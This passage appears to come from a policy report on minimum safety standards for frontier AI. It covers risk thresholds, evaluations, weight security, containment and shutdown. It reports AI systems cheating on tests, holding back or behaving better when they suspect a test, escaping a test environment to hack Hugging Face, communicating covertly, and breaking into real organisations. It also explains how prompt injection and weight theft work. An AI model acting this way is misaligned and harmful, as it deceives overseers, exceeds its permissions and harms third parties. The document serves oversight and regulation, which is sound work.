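| Chance that the attacker gets past the safeguards | 1% | 50% |
| Chance that the attack then succeeds because of the model's help | 0.1% | 10% |
| Expected attacks per year | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2 |

The limit for 1,000 deaths on the extended line is 1 in 100,000. The model's estimated risk is a tenth of that limit using the low guesses and 50,000 times the limit using the high ones. An honest analyst could report either result, and a company that wanted to release the model would prefer the lower one.

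Better data would narrow some of these ranges, but the first two are harder to narrow because they depend on people who adapt. Attackers look for the weakest safeguard and tell each other when they find it, whereas a valve doesn't fail more often because an engineer has published its failure rate. Aviation's numbers largely avoid this problem because the FAA's guidance counts gusts, lightning and bird strikes as outside events but explicitly excludes sabotage.

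Models also change faster than anyone can study them. A chemical plant runs for decades with much the same equipment, while a developer may replace a model within months, and customers can connect the current one to new tools at any time. A risk estimate for one model is little help in judging a successor that can carry out steps that the earlier model failed at.

Even nuclear engineers, with far more data, have produced unstable risk estimates. A critique on the website of the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group often critical of the nuclear industry, compares two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. An accident at Watts Bar was first calculated to be about 13 times as likely as at its sister plant, Sequoyah, but only twice as likely after some recalculation. The critique adds that a backup shutdown system in another design proved much less reliable in practice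 than predicted.

Regulators in these industries know that risk estimates can be weak. The FAA states that a calculation alone is generally not enough to show that a catastrophic failure is sufficiently unlikely, and that its figures supplement engineering judgement. HSE expects operators to adopt recognised good practice whatever their risk estimates show. According to the withdrawn guidance, its policy at chemical sites was not to enforce risk reductions on the basis of the many-deaths limit alone. An AI regulator that approved or rejected models on a calculated probability would rely on such estimates more than HSE or the FAA does, with much less evidence behind them.

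### Capability thresholds as a substitute

AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead of calculating the risk. Testers can observe in a laboratory whether a model has reached a threshold, so they don't have to estimate the frequency of an event that has never happened. This approach resembles HSE's reliance on good practice, since a regulator could set the safeguards for each level of capability without estimating how many people would otherwise die.

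The weakness is that somebody still has to choose the level, and that choice involves an unstated judgement about risk. The illustrative clause on biological weapons, for instance, required that a model raise a novice's chance of success by less than a factor of two. Suppose that doubling this chance also doubles the frequency of attacks that kill 1,000 people. If there would be one such attack every million years without AI, the model adds a risk of 1 in a million a year, well within the extended limit. If there would be one every 10,000 years, the same model, with the same test result, adds a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the limit.

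A capability threshold also doesn't account for how many people use a model or how many similar models are on sale. Ten developers can each stay just below the same threshold while the combined danger grows with every release. The threshold also works only if the tests find the ability, which is a large assumption (see the next section). *Clear, Compelling Arguments* objects to resting a claim of safety mainly on such tests. It argues that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and that tests before release are only one part of the case.

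Capability thresholds can guide everyday decisions, but they need to be based on a risk threshold. With even a rough risk threshold, whoever sets the capability level would have to state how many attempts they expect and how many deaths they would accept, and other people could challenge those figures. It would also expose inconsistencies, such as a company demanding far stronger evidence about cyberattacks than about biological weapons that could kill more people.

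The Future of Life Institute published a proposal in February 2025 that combines the two. It sorts AI systems into tiers by how many of three properties they have to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system with one of them, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold, would need a safety audit before release. For a system with two, the developer would have to submit an assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below "authorized levels", and the authorities in every country where the system is available would have to approve it. The institute put OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, in this tier.

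The proposal argues for having a risk threshold, but it does not state what the authorised levels should be or estimate the risk from o3 or any other system. A regulator could set the levels quickly by borrowing HSE's extended line. Developers would then face the harder task of doing the calculation above, with guesses that differ by a factor of 500,000.

### Training compute as a trigger

A regulator also has to decide which models to examine. The usual trigger is training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 operations in both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and 10^25 in the EU.

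A common approximation is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter (roughly, a model weight) for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 500 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10^25 operations. That is well over the European threshold and just under the American one.

A compute threshold is attractive because a developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an outsider can roughly check the figure against the chips and electricity the company uses. Tests of dangerous abilities offer neither advantage. Large training runs are also expensive, so the threshold exempts almost all small companies. But compute measures the effort put into training, which is only loosely connected to danger.

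Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Suppose the amount needed halves every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 6.25 × 10^24 in four years, putting models that have it below even the European line. As chips become cheaper, more companies would also cross the fixed line with models that are no longer at the frontier. The rule would cover some models that nobody worries about and miss some that are as dangerous as those it was written for.

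A developer can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, which passes on much of the large model's ability at a fraction of the cost. SB 53 does not mention the computing used to train the model that supplied the answers. The laws in California and New York also exclude specialised systems, whatever their size, because a frontier model must be general in its output and adaptable to many tasks. A program that only designs proteins or viruses is therefore not covered, even if it could be very useful to someone making a weapon.

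New York originally also used compute to decide which developers have the heavier duties, but it now uses California's revenue limit. That limit protects small firms, but it would also exempt a start-up with billions from investors and little revenue from those duties, even if its model were as capable as any other.

Lawmakers can update the numbers. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the definitions. It would probably help more to add a second trigger that applies the same rules to any general-purpose model that matches the covered models on a short set of standard tests. This would cover efficient models and those trained on another model's answers. However, a developer wouldn't learn that the law applies until after training the model. Under *California SB 53* (AGORA, 2025), the department must aim for definitions that let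 developers know earlier, if possible.

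## Testing what a model can do

Regulators can use training compute to choose which models to examine, but they need evaluations to find out what those models can do. Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice makes such tests part of a repeated process. A company identifies the risks its model poses, analyses each one and decides whether it is acceptable. If a risk is not acceptable, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), by one of the independent experts who led the drafting, reproduces the final text.

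### From a threat to a threshold

Testers must know which threat they are testing for before they can design a test. The Code names four that every signatory must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or powerful decision-makers. Signatories must also look for other risks and write scenarios describing how each harm could occur. If a scenario has a chemistry graduate using the model to make a known nerve agent, testers know which tasks to set and whose skills to imitate. If a chatbot sways voters over months of conversation, they need to run experiments on persuasion instead.

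The company then defines tiers of risk, mainly by capability. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be beyond what the model can do now, so that they can give warning of the next dangerous ability.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 shows such thresholds in use. The company judged that the model had passed its CB-1 threshold, at which a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, at which a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. Anthropic therefore released the model in two forms. Fable 5.1, for general use, has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 has looser ones and is available only to vetted users.

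Anthropic holds the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty". No test score corresponds to being able to replace a rare expert, so another company could conclude from the same results that the model had crossed the threshold.

### Drawing out the full ability

A model may fail a test because the question was badly worded, because it refused to answer or because it had too little time. Elicitation means removing such obstacles to find out what the model can do. Testers rewrite prompts, add tools, allow more computing per answer or train the model further. Under the Code, they must at least match the skill of the attackers in the scenario and the tools that ordinary users will have.

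The danger a model poses depends heavily on how many attempts an attacker can make. If a model writes a working attack program in 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. A test that allowed only one attempt would badly understate the danger. Extra attempts help an attacker less when they can't easily tell a good answer from a bad one, as with a recipe for a toxin.

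Elicitation can also make a model look better than it is. If testers try fifty prompts and report the best score on the same questions, that score is partly luck. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, recommends dividing the questions into separate sets: two to five questions for exploring, 70–80% for adjusting prompts, and the remaining 20–30% for the final score.

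This makes the score fairer but less precise. A test with 250 questions might leave 50 for the final score. If the model answers 15 of them correctly, its score is 30%, with a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 43%. If the threshold is 40%, the model's true rate could plausibly be above it. With 500 questions in the final set, the same score would have an interval of about 26% to 34%, which is entirely below the threshold. Under a limit on the upper end of the interval, like the one in the illustrative clause on biological weapons, the model would fail on the smaller test and pass on the larger.

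Some models cheat on tests, for instance by looking up the answers online or finding a solution file that the testers left behind. This inflates their scores for the ability being tested, but it can also give testers useful information about how a model behaves. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) once set a hacking task that was impossible because of a configuration mistake, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases.

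### Safeguards, margins and the decision

Testing a model with its safeguards off shows what an attacker could get from a stolen model or a successful jailbreak, while testing with them on shows how hard a jailbreak is. The Code requires companies to attack their own safeguards, and to do so more thoroughly the more they rely on those safeguards when judging a model safe.

The company must next estimate the probability and severity of harm. It may use words such as "moderate" or "critical" instead of numbers, which nobody can yet calculate reliably. It must also leave a safety margin in case the tests missed some abilities, the model is improved after testing, or someone gets round the safeguards. The Code doesn't fix the size of the margin. With a threshold of 40%, one company might stop at 30% and another at 39%, and both could call their margin appropriate.

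A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. It explains why in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and lists the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. The report includes at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples help a reader understand a test but are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1% of runs, there is only about a 5% chance that any of the five will show it.

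Changes to a model can invalidate earlier test results. When a company deliberately makes a change that undermines its earlier reasoning, it must repeat the full cycle before the new version goes on sale. Giving a model new tools or more computing per answer can count as such a change. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or a stronger model is about to replace them.

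If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days after the model goes on sale. Before the release, the AI Office then receives only an interim version.

### When the tests have to happen

When a model is tested during training, the developer can still change the data or the method. The Code requires lighter tests at points the company chooses, such as each time it has used a certain amount of computing. It requires the full cycle only before the model goes on sale. A company could therefore use a new model internally for months with only the lighter tests, as long as the results showed no cause for alarm.

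That gap has become more serious because developers now give their models long tasks inside their own systems, where a model may be able to alter code or influence the training of its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misbehaviour is more likely to come from internal use than from customers' use. The company reviews models before deploying them internally, but that is its own policy.

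A minimum standard could close the gap by requiring the same tests before a model's first internal use as before its release. But developers produce many intermediate versions, and testing each one for a month would halt research. A workable rule might require the full month of tests only when a model is clearly more capable than its predecessors, or before it is first allowed to change important systems.

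Tests can do harm, as UK AISI's incident of July 2026 showed. The institute had allowed internet access during a hacking test because a real attacker would have it, and Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute paused its riskiest hacking tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October it had restricted internet access, begun monitoring runs as they happened and resumed most of its work. These restrictions are sensible, but they make a test less like the attack it is meant to imitate.

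### What an outside evaluator needs

A company that tests its own model has a financial interest in the result. The Code therefore also requires independent evaluators, with two exceptions. A company can do without them if its model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searches properly and finds nobody qualified. A public call that stays open for 20 business days can count as a proper search. The second exception could become an easy way to avoid independent testing, because few people have both the necessary skills and the security arrangements. A company that relies on it must treat the missing tests as an additional source of uncertainty.

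An evaluator with an ordinary customer account mostly learns how often the model refuses. According to Zacherl's text, adequate access includes the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It can also include activations, the numbers inside the model as it runs. Evaluators also need earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers who can tell a real failure from a software bug. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests. It also forbids the company to store or analyse the evaluators' questions without permission, since a developer that knew them could train its next model to answer them. Checking whether the company keeps its promises is a separate job, done by auditors.

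### Safety cases

Test results do not by themselves show that a model is safe enough to release. That conclusion also requires an argument, which a safety case sets out. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965.

A developer might claim that a model can't help a novice make a known weapon. A low score on a biology test supports that claim only if the questions resemble the real task, the testers drew out the model's full ability and the model did its best. Each of those conditions needs its own evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* follows this structure, arguing from eight main claims, the first being that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which isn't an independent check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

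*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, by three safety researchers at the University of York, argues that AI developers and researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but little of the method. It objects to relying mainly on tests of the finished model because engineers in other industries begin the safety case before they design a system and revise it until the system is retired. An AI safety case begun that early would have to justify decisions such as adopting a design that improves performance but makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

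The paper also criticises a published diagram for linking evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack without an argument connecting the two. It warns of "paper safety", in which the document exists to approve a decision the company has already made. Ryan Greenblatt, a critic of AI safety cases, thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. The York researchers reply that a proper safety case requires collecting evidence throughout development.

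The researchers are persuasive on timing, but engineers in older industries usually know how a design choice affects the chance of failure. AI developers often can't predict which abilities a training method will produce, so they will probably have to rely more on testing the finished model than makers of aircraft engines do. The researchers also object to turning safety cases into fixed rules, because the method depends on fitting the argument to the system. A minimum standard could allow for that by setting the questions every case must answer, and the date by which developers must start answering them, while leaving the argument to the developer.

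### Models that recognise a test

The most serious problem with current tests is that models often suspect they are being tested. UK AISI ran alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, on a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in such an evaluation (UK AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

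The model did not necessarily behave differently in all of those 96% of cases. It might have the same suspicion in real use, or the suspicion might not affect what it does. Anthropic uses a narrower measure, which counts only cases where signals inside the model connect the suspicion to a specific choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that 43% of test transcripts for Mythos 5.2 met this standard, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no indication of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

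Experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) explains that a model did more covert harm when researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, and less when they increased it. Good results on alignment tests therefore probably overstate how well models behave outside tests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and in 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 runs, testers will see about 12 incidents, a rate of 1.2%. If it never suspects a test in real use, the true rate there is 5%, more than four times as high. Testers couldn't reliably estimate that rate from the other 40 runs, which would contain only about two incidents. But if the model suspects a test just as often in real use, 1.2% is about right.

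A model's bad behaviour is still informative when the model suspects it is being tested. When UK AISI replicated Mythos 5's hacking incident, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recommends that testers count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

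Recognising a test does not help a model solve a problem that is beyond it, so a high score without cheating still shows a real ability. A low score is less reliable, because the model may have held back. The Code classes holding back as deception and requires testers to minimise the risk of it.

The simplest remedy, which NAAIMES recommends, is to report test results together with how often the model mentioned being tested. But the guide warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Evaluators can look in the model's activations for a suspicion that it is being tested, suppress that suspicion and run the test again. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models for deception, argues that outside testers therefore need access to the model's internals. A minimum standard could then limit how much a model's behaviour may change when testers suppress its suspicion. The result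 would still depend on how well they suppressed it, which is hard to check.

### Comparing results between countries

Governments have tried to develop common testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). They founded it in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). China, where companies develop the best open-weight models, is not a member.

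The network has published three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot in November 2024. In February 2025 a larger group tested models' hacking abilities and how well they follow safety rules in different languages. The third test, run in July 2025 without the United States, examined agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) found no later published exercise, a long gap given how much agents have changed since.

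The fraud and leak tests covered nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others judged their behaviour. People who could see the judges' verdicts then checked the transcripts. The exercise was meant to find problems in the method, and the models' results were not the main focus (*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, 2026). It can't show whether a model that passes in Singapore would also pass in France.

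The network's *Best Practice* guide, completed in July 2026, makes comparison easier but covers only part of what a minimum standard needs. It deals with existing tests that a computer can grade, and leaves out safeguards, how models tend to behave, studies of how much models help novices, and the interpretation of results. It mentions agents only briefly, though the network plans to work on them next.

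The guide shows why two countries may disagree about the same model even on simple tests. Their institutes can use identical questions and grading but different prompts, and the institute that puts more work into elicitation will find more ability. Two cloud providers may also run the same model with different settings, one of which lowers its performance. Scores can therefore be compared only if each institute publishes the model version, the provider, the number of attempts, the computing power allowed per answer and whether the safeguards were on.

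Secrecy is a harder obstacle. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, but would withhold sensitive test data about weapons and hacking because attackers could use it and developers might train models on it. These tests are therefore the hardest for other countries to check. In the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), nine governments and nine companies agreed to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, which does not address this problem. A country's experts will probably need to see the secret questions or help run the test before it accepts another country's weapons tests in place of its own.

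## Securing model weights and keeping systems contained

A developer's safeguards work only while the developer controls the model, and most of them are outside the weights. When a customer asks a hosted model for help with a weapon, separate programs on the developer's servers can screen the question and the answer, and staff can close the account. A thief who runs a copy on other machines avoids these safeguards and can train the copy to stop refusing requests. The developer can't repair the stolen copy or switch it off.

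Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. The American research organisation RAND noted in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, while running a model of that time cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. Running today's largest models takes more equipment. A model with 3 trillion parameters fills about 3 terabytes at one byte per parameter, so it needs at least 16 chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each. Few individuals have those, but a state or a large criminal group could get them. The owner may never discover the theft, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged, as SecurityWeek points out.

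The size of the weights helps the defender. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the US think tank IAPS, notes that nobody can memorise terabytes of numbers or pass them on in conversation, and that they are hard to move secretly. Copying 3 terabytes takes 50 minutes at a gigabyte per second. If the machines holding the weights can send out only a megabyte per second, it takes about 35 days, which gives the security team a good chance of noticing.

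### RAND's five levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and identified 38 ways to steal model weights. It then defined five security levels, each based on the kind of attacker that a system at that level could probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget, up to | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | $1,000 | Passwords and up-to-date software |
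| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | $10,000 | Two-step login and encrypted storage |
| 3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | $1 million | Few, central copies; software that lets staff use the model without copying it |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | $10 million | Weights that stay encrypted even while the model runs |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Isolated networks and physical limits on how fast data can leave |

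Some of these measures are cheap. RAND advised companies to start immediately by letting fewer people access the weights, watching for insider threats and hiring outside teams to imitate attackers. But *Security*, a May 2025 talk, reported that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops.

The upper levels are much harder to reach and to verify. An outside team can imitate a hacker with $10,000, but only a major intelligence agency could imitate an attacker with $1 billion. A developer claiming to have reached level 5 would therefore have to rely mainly on an argument about the design, like a safety case. Isolating the model also conflicts with selling access to it, since customers expect to reach it online at any hour.

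Several groups have since worked on the highest level, level 5. A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, has brought together more than 50 participants, including AI companies, chip suppliers and security officials, to write a standard for it. The first version concentrates on what companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's study, argues that market forces won't be enough (Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*). A company whose weights are stolen loses its investment, but the thieves' victims bear the rest of the damage.

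Even perfect protection of the weights would not protect the methods used to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) finds 44 ways to steal such methods and proposes five more security levels for protecting them. Some of these methods can be explained in a brief conversation, so limits on data transfer cannot stop them from leaking that way.

### What current baselines demand

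The EU's AI Act requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity for the most capable models and the buildings that house them. Under the Code of Practice, each company must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. It must keep a register of every place where it stores the weights, encrypt them, review who has access and commission outside security reviews. The Code also counts a model as an insider threat if it copies itself to outside systems or sabotages its developer. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim. It does not have to protect a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download.

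SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it protects unreleased weights from "internal or external parties", and to do what it described. The developer must report theft of the weights only if it leads to death or injury.

The British government published a code of 13 principles for AI cybersecurity in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The standard covers developers and ordinary businesses that run AI systems, and concentrates on attacks specific to AI, such as planting false data in a training set.

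In the United States, the standards agency NIST has a draft on securing AI data centres. According to the law firm Wiley's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), the draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), analyses threats and gaps and offers basic recommendations. NIST is also adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI and plans separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. At a workshop that NIST (2026) held in July, speakers presented a standard for RAND's level 3 and another for level 5.

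| Baseline | Attacker assumed | Main measures | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Chosen by the company; at least non-state outsiders and insiders | Register of copies, encryption, access reviews, outside checks | Voluntary, but a recognised way to meet a legal duty |
| SB 53 | Any internal or external party | Whatever the developer describes | Law, for large developers |
| UK code and ETSI standard | No fixed level; attacks peculiar to AI | Inventory of systems, supplier checks, monitoring, a way to restore a sound version | Voluntary |
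| NIST's data centre draft | Threats to purpose-built AI facilities | Basic recommendations | None |

None of these baselines explicitly requires a company to withstand a determined state. Yet the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats capable states and sophisticated insiders as the attackers AI data centres must expect. The EU Code comes closest, because a company must consider its model's abilities when deciding which attackers to defend against, but the company can still conclude that no state is interested.

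A minimum standard could remove that choice by tying RAND's levels to capability thresholds. For instance, a developer might need level 3 if its model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and level 4 if its model could replace a rare weapons expert. IAPS recommends writing a standard in phases, starting with current best practice, which would at least give companies time to build. Waiting is risky because a model may reach the next threshold in months, while a secure data centre takes years.

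### What recent breaches reveal

In October 2026 Cathedral, a months-old security startup, announced that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's internal systems in under 12 hours. The agents exploited flaws in business software and reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it was limited to some sales, personnel and IT systems. It said Cathedral had spent days failing to get into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's software. It also said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day (Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

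The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws, while Cathedral says it followed research standards (Abdullahi (2026), in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Both have a commercial interest in their own account, since Cathedral sells security and Anthropic relies on its customers' trust.

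According to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), Anthropic reports that the intruders did not reach model weights, source code or customers' conversations. The incident is therefore poor evidence about how well Anthropic protects its weights, but it is more useful for judging suppliers, which a standard covering only the developer's own systems would miss. It is also relevant to RAND's newer study, because staff may discuss research methods in meetings and messages.

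A supplier was also the weak point in April, when a group reportedly used Claude Mythos Preview without permission. Anthropic had restricted the model to about 40 companies because of its hacking ability. The group got in with a contractor's credentials and information from a breach at another company, and Anthropic found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor (SiliconANGLE (2026)). The group could use the model but did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still revoke the group's access. RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

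### Containment

Weight security keeps people from taking a model, while containment limits what the model itself can reach while it runs, such as networks, files, passwords and other agents. Containment matters even for a model with no bad tendencies, because an attacker can hijack an agent through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, cites the view of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that developers may never eliminate prompt injection, because a language model has no clear boundary between instructions and data. A standard can require that an agent have only the permissions its task needs, so that a hijacked one does little damage, but it can't sensibly require an agent that nobody can hijack.

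The most serious known containment failure happened at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. Agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they obtained a limited amount of private data. They were mainly looking for answers to the test, according to Kahn and Forlini's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (2026). The agents also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

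OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. During a test of 898 tasks, agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate and shared what they learned. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. Some agents refused to take part after seeing what the others were doing.

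People had several chances to stop the agents. In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the security team dealt with an outage that agents had caused, without understanding why it had happened, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before an alert at OpenAI prompted the company to investigate. OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

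The incident concerns containment during internal use, since nobody stole any weights and the main model was never on sale. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including models that evade oversight, but lets them choose the measures. OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or a test. Responders to the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. These rules would make reasonable minimum requirements, but at present they are only OpenAI's own, although the incident has also led to a lawsuit and EU inquiries.

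After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April, according to the security company Sophos. Neither Anthropic nor the victims had noticed at the time, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Spot checks can easily miss events this rare. If each incident involved one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have only about a 2% chance of including any of them. Monitoring therefore has to cover every run in which a model could reach real systems, and do so during the run, because a review three months later can't protect the victim.

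### Shutdown

A shutdown duty requires a developer to be able to stop a system and keep it stopped. The Paris Declaration includes a clause on shutdown. Earlier, in September 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down the models under their control.

A useful shutdown duty has to specify who may order a data centre switched off, how fast staff must act and who can approve a restart. OpenAI listed unclear rules on these points among the problems it had to fix. Speed matters because agents work in parallel. If 1,000 of them keep running for the 30 minutes allowed for OpenAI's responders to act, they do 500 hours of work. The company plans to automate shutdown for severe cases.

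The controls must also be out of the model's reach. An agent with administrator access to a system may be able to disable a stop command that runs on it. A regulator could require a separate shutdown mechanism and regular drills, as safety rules in other industries do for emergency systems.

A complete shutdown can itself do harm if hospitals or power companies depend on the model. The duty should therefore include smaller steps, such as stopping one run, withdrawing an agent's passwords or returning customers to an earlier version. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI deactivated the research model, encrypted it and barred researchers from using it (OpenAI (2026)). This caused little disruption because the model had no customers.

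### Open-weight models

These measures don't work for a model whose weights are public. RAND excluded such models from its study because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anyone can download it. The developer can't monitor what people do with their copies, and a shutdown order would stop only the copies the developer runs.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is also narrowing. UK AISI found that two leading open-weight models had about the same hacking ability as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025, and it is still somewhat longer for extended attacks. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed none of the 41 tasks in one set of hard hacking tasks, while the best closed models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. But TechInformed adds that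 Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks.

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, doubts that restricting closed models is worthwhile if open ones soon catch up. The measured gap between the two suggests that restrictions give defenders some months to prepare. That time is useful in cybersecurity, where they can repair software, but less useful against biological weapons, because developing vaccines and stockpiling protective equipment usually take longer.

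A minimum standard can still require developers to take steps before release, while they have the only copy of the weights. Moonshot took one such step with Kimi K3.1 Pro, removing material on cyberattacks from the training data and practice tasks while keeping general coding. It launched the model as a hosted service on 23 October 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 4 November. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own test of exploiting software flaws, a version without these cuts scored 90.5% and the launched version 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores of 33.3% for the previous model, K3, and 85.7% for DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash.

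The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of its improvement over K3, probably because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as writing a good one. Anyone with the weights and suitable data can also train the model further on attacks. Removing knowledge may work better in biology, where a model that has never seen a laboratory method can't easily work it out from general skill.

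Moonshot says it aims not to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights. A regulator could make this aim stricter and easier to test by requiring that an open-weight model be no better at cyberattacks than the best one already available for download. By Moonshot's figures, this rule would have allowed the released version, which scored below DeepSeek's model, and blocked the version without the cuts, which scored above it. The rule's serious weakness is that a single developer outside its reach can raise the limit for everyone by publishing a stronger model.

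Before a developer publishes a model's weights, testers should act as attackers would, removing the model's refusals and trying to train the missing abilities back in on a budget that a criminal group could afford. The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service first and publish the weights only if no serious problem appears. Moonshot's plan allowed at most 12 days between hosting and publication, which is a short time for finding rare failures. Until publication, the ordinary rules on theft can apply, and the EU Code and SB 53 both cover unreleased weights.

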